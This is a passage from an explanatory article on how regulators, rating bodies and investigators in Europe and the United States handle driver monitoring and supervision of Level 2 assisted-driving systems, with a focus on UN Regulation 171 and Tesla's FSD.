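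UNECE, the United Nations commission that oversees international vehicle rules, acknowledges part of this gap in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs Level 2 systems. The regulation defines disengagement as the system's finding that the driver cannot currently perceive, plan or decide safely and intervene. This definition describes a mental state, but the required checks cover only the hands and the direction of the eyes or head. The introduction states that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

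### From the first request to a stop

The original version of Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024. It requires the car to track the driver's gaze, and lets it use head position when it cannot determine gaze or when the head reveals inattention sooner. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. At speeds above 10 km/h, the car has to respond within these times if the driver keeps looking away:

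| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a stop | 600 m |

Manufacturers may use shorter times or skip stages. The limits for hands are looser. The car must ask for hands on the wheel after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must add sound or vibration within another 10 seconds, and begin to bring itself to a stop within 10 more. A driver who ignores every request could travel a kilometre at 120 km/h with both hands off the wheel. If the car has to begin such a stop more than once because of prolonged inattention, it must block reactivation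 of the system until the car is next started.

The obstacle on Pipkorn and colleagues' track was about 3 seconds away when it came into view, so a driver who had just looked down could have hit it before the first request was due. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a paper by the advocacy group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That study predates Level 2 cars. A car that keeps its lane makes a long glance less dangerous, but only while the automation works.

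Repeated short glances are also hard to regulate. The driver counts as attentive again after looking back for a "sufficient duration" of at least 200 milliseconds. With that minimum alone, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time without triggering a request. UNECE requires manufacturers to counter such patterns but leaves the method to them. It does the same for long periods without driver input, suggesting a drowsiness check but not specifying how soon.

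### Europe's rules keep expanding

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a first set of amendments lets cars start manoeuvres themselves and omit requests to hold the wheel. A United Nations notice (2025) made these amendments binding from 26 September 2025 on the countries that apply the regulation. Without the hands-on requests, safety depends much more on monitoring the driver's gaze, which cannot identify a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

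A second set followed within a year, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records its adoption in June 2026. If it follows the same procedure as the first set, which gave countries six months to object, it cannot become binding before about the end of 2026.

The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) show that some governments had doubts. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier version was safe enough, or had evaluated it before changing it. The head of the drafting group replied that each round added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems. That did not answer the question, since adding uses is safe only if drivers can supervise them. The committee's chair said the committee would welcome safety data.

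The European Union also requires drowsiness warnings in ordinary driving. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires a car to warn a driver whose sleepiness reaches a level equivalent to 8 on the nine-point Karolinska scale. Flynn-Evans and colleagues' participants averaged between 5.9 and 6.9 after supervising a simulated car, so many would not have received a warning. The ten drivers who gave up in Schrauf and colleagues' motorway experiment averaged 8.5. The threshold therefore suits drivers who are close to giving up better than those whose attention has only begun to decline.

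Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 requires a distraction warning when the driver looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. It has applied to all new cars since July 2026. It requires an earlier warning at motorway speed than Regulation 171 does, although it covers fewer directions of gaze.

In 2026 the United Nations adopted international versions of both rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026; GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). All 35 countries present voted for each.

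### Consumer ratings and the American approach

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, has used stricter limits than the law. Its 2023 protocol, which a new edition replaced in 2026, counted a driver as distracted after a single look away of 3 seconds, or after glances away that added up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Regulation 171 leaves such repeated glances to manufacturers. The protocol counted eyes closed for 3 seconds as sleep.

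The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, rates the safeguards on partial automation. It wants systems to monitor both gaze and hands, escalate alerts quickly and lock out drivers who ignore them. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, 11 of the 14 systems received the lowest grade and none received the highest.

| Rule or rating | Signal | When it requires a warning or counts distraction |
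|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171, original version | Gaze or head position | 5 seconds |
| Regulation 171, original version | Hands on the wheel | 5 seconds, or 10 with the eyes confirmed on the road |
| EU distraction rule | Downward gaze | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h |
| EU drowsiness rule | Signs of sleepiness | A level, not a time: 8 on the Karolinska scale |
| Euro NCAP, 2023 protocol | Gaze | 3 seconds at once, or 10 seconds in any 30 |

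No federal standard in the United States sets a comparable timetable for Level 2 warnings. Manufacturers certify their own cars, must report certain crashes to the road safety agency NHTSA, and may have to recall cars if the agency finds a defect. NHTSA can therefore act on a design that meets every written rule but fails in use, though it usually does so only after crashes have happened.

### Whether prompts restore attention

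A warning can make a driver look up without making them think about the road. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of prompt, spoken traffic messages, in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*. They asked whether the messages also kept drivers more alert between messages.

Thirty-nine people with an average age of about 27 completed two drives on a monotonous simulated motorway, about 90 minutes in all. The car controlled its speed while the participants steered, so this was Level 1 automation and not strictly supervision. Electronic signs above the road showed five different messages. One, about roadworks 100 metres ahead in the participant's own lane, required them to take full control by pressing a lever. The other four required no action but were worded so similarly that participants had to read the whole text.

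The messages appeared only as text in one drive, while in the other the car also read them aloud. Twenty participants did the text-only drive first, and 19 did the drive with spoken messages first.

With spoken messages, participants distinguished the critical message from the others slightly better and took over much earlier, 158 metres before the sign instead of 67. At the speed limit of 110 km/h, that is about 3 seconds earlier. Most of this gain comes from the study's design, because the recording started 250 metres before the sign, when nobody could read the text yet. It shows that telling drivers something early helps, but it is weak evidence about their attention.

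The researchers measured attention using the brake lights of the car in front. Participants had to ignore the lights when they flashed for half a second, and brake when they stayed on as the car slowed. The researchers measured theta, alpha and beta power in the five seconds before the lights came on, using 31 people with clean recordings, but did not analyse event-related potentials.

Only alpha changed. In the group that started with text, it was higher in the second drive, when the car read the messages aloud. In the group that started with spoken messages, it did not differ significantly between the drives. Pi-Ruano and colleagues take this to mean that early spoken messages had a lasting benefit, protecting people from the usual loss of vigilance.

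The statistics do not support that conclusion. Call the rise in alpha from the first drive to the second *a* in the text-first group and *b* in the speech-first group. The significant result was an interaction between group and message type (p = .024). Because each group had the two message types in opposite order, this interaction depends on the sum of the rises:

- effect that reached significance: a + b
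- effect that would show protection: a − b

The sum shows only that alpha rose over the session, as it does in most long drives. The difference corresponds to the main effect of message type, and the paper reports no such effect for alpha. The result for response bias, which is how readily participants judged a message to be critical, has the same problem. The interaction was significant (p = .027), but the main effect of message type was not (p = .11).

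The speech-first group braked sooner, after 1.8 seconds on average against 2.15 for the text-first group, and kept this advantage in the text-only drive. But both groups had completed a questionnaire about everyday attentiveness before driving, and on its usual scoring the speech-first group was already more attentive. If spoken messages had made people more alert, the text-first group should have braked clearly sooner once it started hearing them, but its average fell only from 2.2 to 2.1 seconds.

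Warnings in real cars can also teach drivers to do only what the sensor requires. In a month-long IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people used Tesla's Autopilot, which then checked for hands on the wheel by measuring steering torque. About half the warnings came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel. As drivers learned the warning sequence, they did more things unrelated to driving and nudged the wheel in time to stop the warnings escalating. The number of escalated warnings therefore fell over the month, and a count of warnings alone would wrongly suggest that drivers had become more attentive.

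Gaze-based reminders are harder to satisfy without looking up, but they did not prevent the crashes in Pipkorn and colleagues' track experiment. Prompts may therefore need to check whether the driver understands what is happening on the road. For example, the car could occasionally ask what the vehicle ahead had just done. Such questions might help, because participants in Baldwin and colleagues' study sometimes noticed that their minds had wandered only when a tone interrupted them. But a question can also distract the driver, and a driver who answers correctly may still expect the car to brake on its own.

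### Investigations in the United States

The largest body of public evidence about supervision on the road concerns Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that also changes lanes and responds to traffic signals. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that the company recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to ensure drivers paid more attention while using Autopilot, its simpler system.

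NHTSA has since opened two investigations into FSD. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the first began in October 2024 after four crashes, including one in which a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. The investigation examines whether the system detects when fog, glare or dust is blinding its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

In March 2026 NHTSA raised this investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, a step it takes when the evidence suggests a significant defect. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency was looking at nine crashes and found that FSD had not detected the poor visibility or alerted drivers until just before impact. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes. NHTSA was not convinced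 that updates had fixed the problem, because failures had occurred both before and after them.

The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to notice fog without help, but NHTSA is investigating the alerts anyway. It therefore treats timely warnings as part of the car's safety, not only as a convenience for the driver.

The second investigation began in October 2025 and covers 2.9 million cars. It concerns reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, and by December it included 62 complaints, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Many drivers in crashes told regulators that the car had behaved erratically without warning. Tesla argues, in court and with regulators, that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

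### Drivers asleep at the wheel

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the transportation secretary, asking for action on drivers who sleep while their Teslas drive. He cited an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Tesla says that its driver-assistance systems need "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA had responded to a request for comment on the letter when Claims Journal published its report.

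Krishnamoorthi asked whether the cabin camera works when drivers wear sunglasses or cover the lens, and set a deadline of 30 September. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes owners who defeat the camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC that the taboo against it had faded as the system improved.

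The videos prove that monitoring can fail, but we can't tell from them how often it does. People post them because they are striking, some may be staged, and nobody knows how many similar drives went unfilmed. Estimating a rate would require Tesla's own records of eye closure for each hour of driving.

The letter also objects to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects drowsiness. Flynn-Evans and colleagues' experiments support that concern, since supervising made sleepiness more apparent than steering did. But a car that keeps its lane may protect a driver who would have fallen asleep anyway. A message to stop and rest would be safer.

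Crash reports are also difficult to interpret. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been using driver assistance, while a Tesla executive said the driver had pressed the accelerator. Investigators had not confirmed either claim.

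*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identifies three more fatal crashes in which federal records list Autopilot or FSD as engaged. This does not establish that the system caused the crashes or that the drivers were inattentive, and redactions in the records make both harder to check.

### Approval in Europe

European regulators assess a system before it goes on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under Regulation 171. According to Popa, the approval followed 18 months of work, 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and checks against more than 400 requirements. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using the system. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests.

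The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers cannot see how well the monitoring detected inattentive drivers. The quiz may correct some misunderstandings about what the car can do, but some participants in Pipkorn and colleagues' study expected the car to act despite clear instructions.

Europe also has no central agency that investigates crashes involving these systems. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls this "driving blind" compared with the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records the adoption of guidance for approval authorities on exchanging incident information through a shared database. This could help authorities learn from each other's cases, but it does not provide independent investigators.

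### When supervising is the job

Professional operators can also fail to watch the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car supervised by a single operator killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

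The car had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but it never correctly predicted her path. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for ineffective oversight of its operators and for failing to guard against complacency. The company had cut its crews from two people to one, and managers rarely reviewed the camera footage of the operators.

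Gaze monitoring would have suited this case well because the operator was looking down. A second person might also have noticed, although two people can each rely on the other to watch. The crash is poor evidence about operators who keep their eyes on the road. For them, an employer can take other steps that a carmaker can't, such as limiting shifts, scheduling breaks and checking how often each operator catches small errors.

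### Three directions for policy

Krishnamoorthi and many regulators want better monitoring. Engineers can reduce the problems posed by sunglasses, covered lenses and doll heads, for example by preventing the car from driving unless its camera detects a living face. Regulation 171 already prohibits a system from activating if it cannot monitor the driver. If the camera loses track of the driver's gaze during a drive, however, the only specific requirement is that the system not take the car out of its lane. Better cameras would prevent some crashes caused by sleeping or distracted drivers, but stricter thresholds would produce more false alarms, and drivers might respond as the IIHS participants did.

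ETSC opposes giving drivers even less to do. It argues that looking at the road does not guarantee readiness to act, and that people naturally become less attentive as systems become more capable. The first point is consistent with the test-track crashes. The second is less certain, given the Utah researchers' null results on real interstates, although those drivers were not alone in the car.

Norway took a position between these two. Its representative welcomed the stronger monitoring in the 2026 amendments, but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 too close to full automation. The driver would then have very little to do but would still have full responsibility.

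Restrictions usually concern the type of road. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) defines a "highway-like road" as one with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier between directions and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. These roads have fewer hazards, but they are also monotonous, so supervisors are most likely to drift off on them. Ahlström and colleagues' Swedish results suggest restricting the time of day as well, since automation increased sleepiness mainly at night. A night-time limit would have a drawback if tired people drove manually instead, without automation to keep them in their lane.

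The third option is to remove the supervisor. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must document the case that the system is safe and maintain an organisation that manages its risks. In the United States, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification that the cars meet federal standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

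Removing the supervisor from an automated car removes the risk of an inattentive supervisor, but also any protection an attentive one provides. It makes roads safer only if the system alone has fewer serious crashes than the system and its supervisor together. The two are difficult to compare because test drivers prevent some of the crashes the system would have had alone. Developers can replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it, but the estimate depends on how accurately the simulation predicts the behavior of other road users. Until a system is ready to drive alone on public roads, developers usually need people to supervise it there, and those people face the same task as the operator in Tempe.
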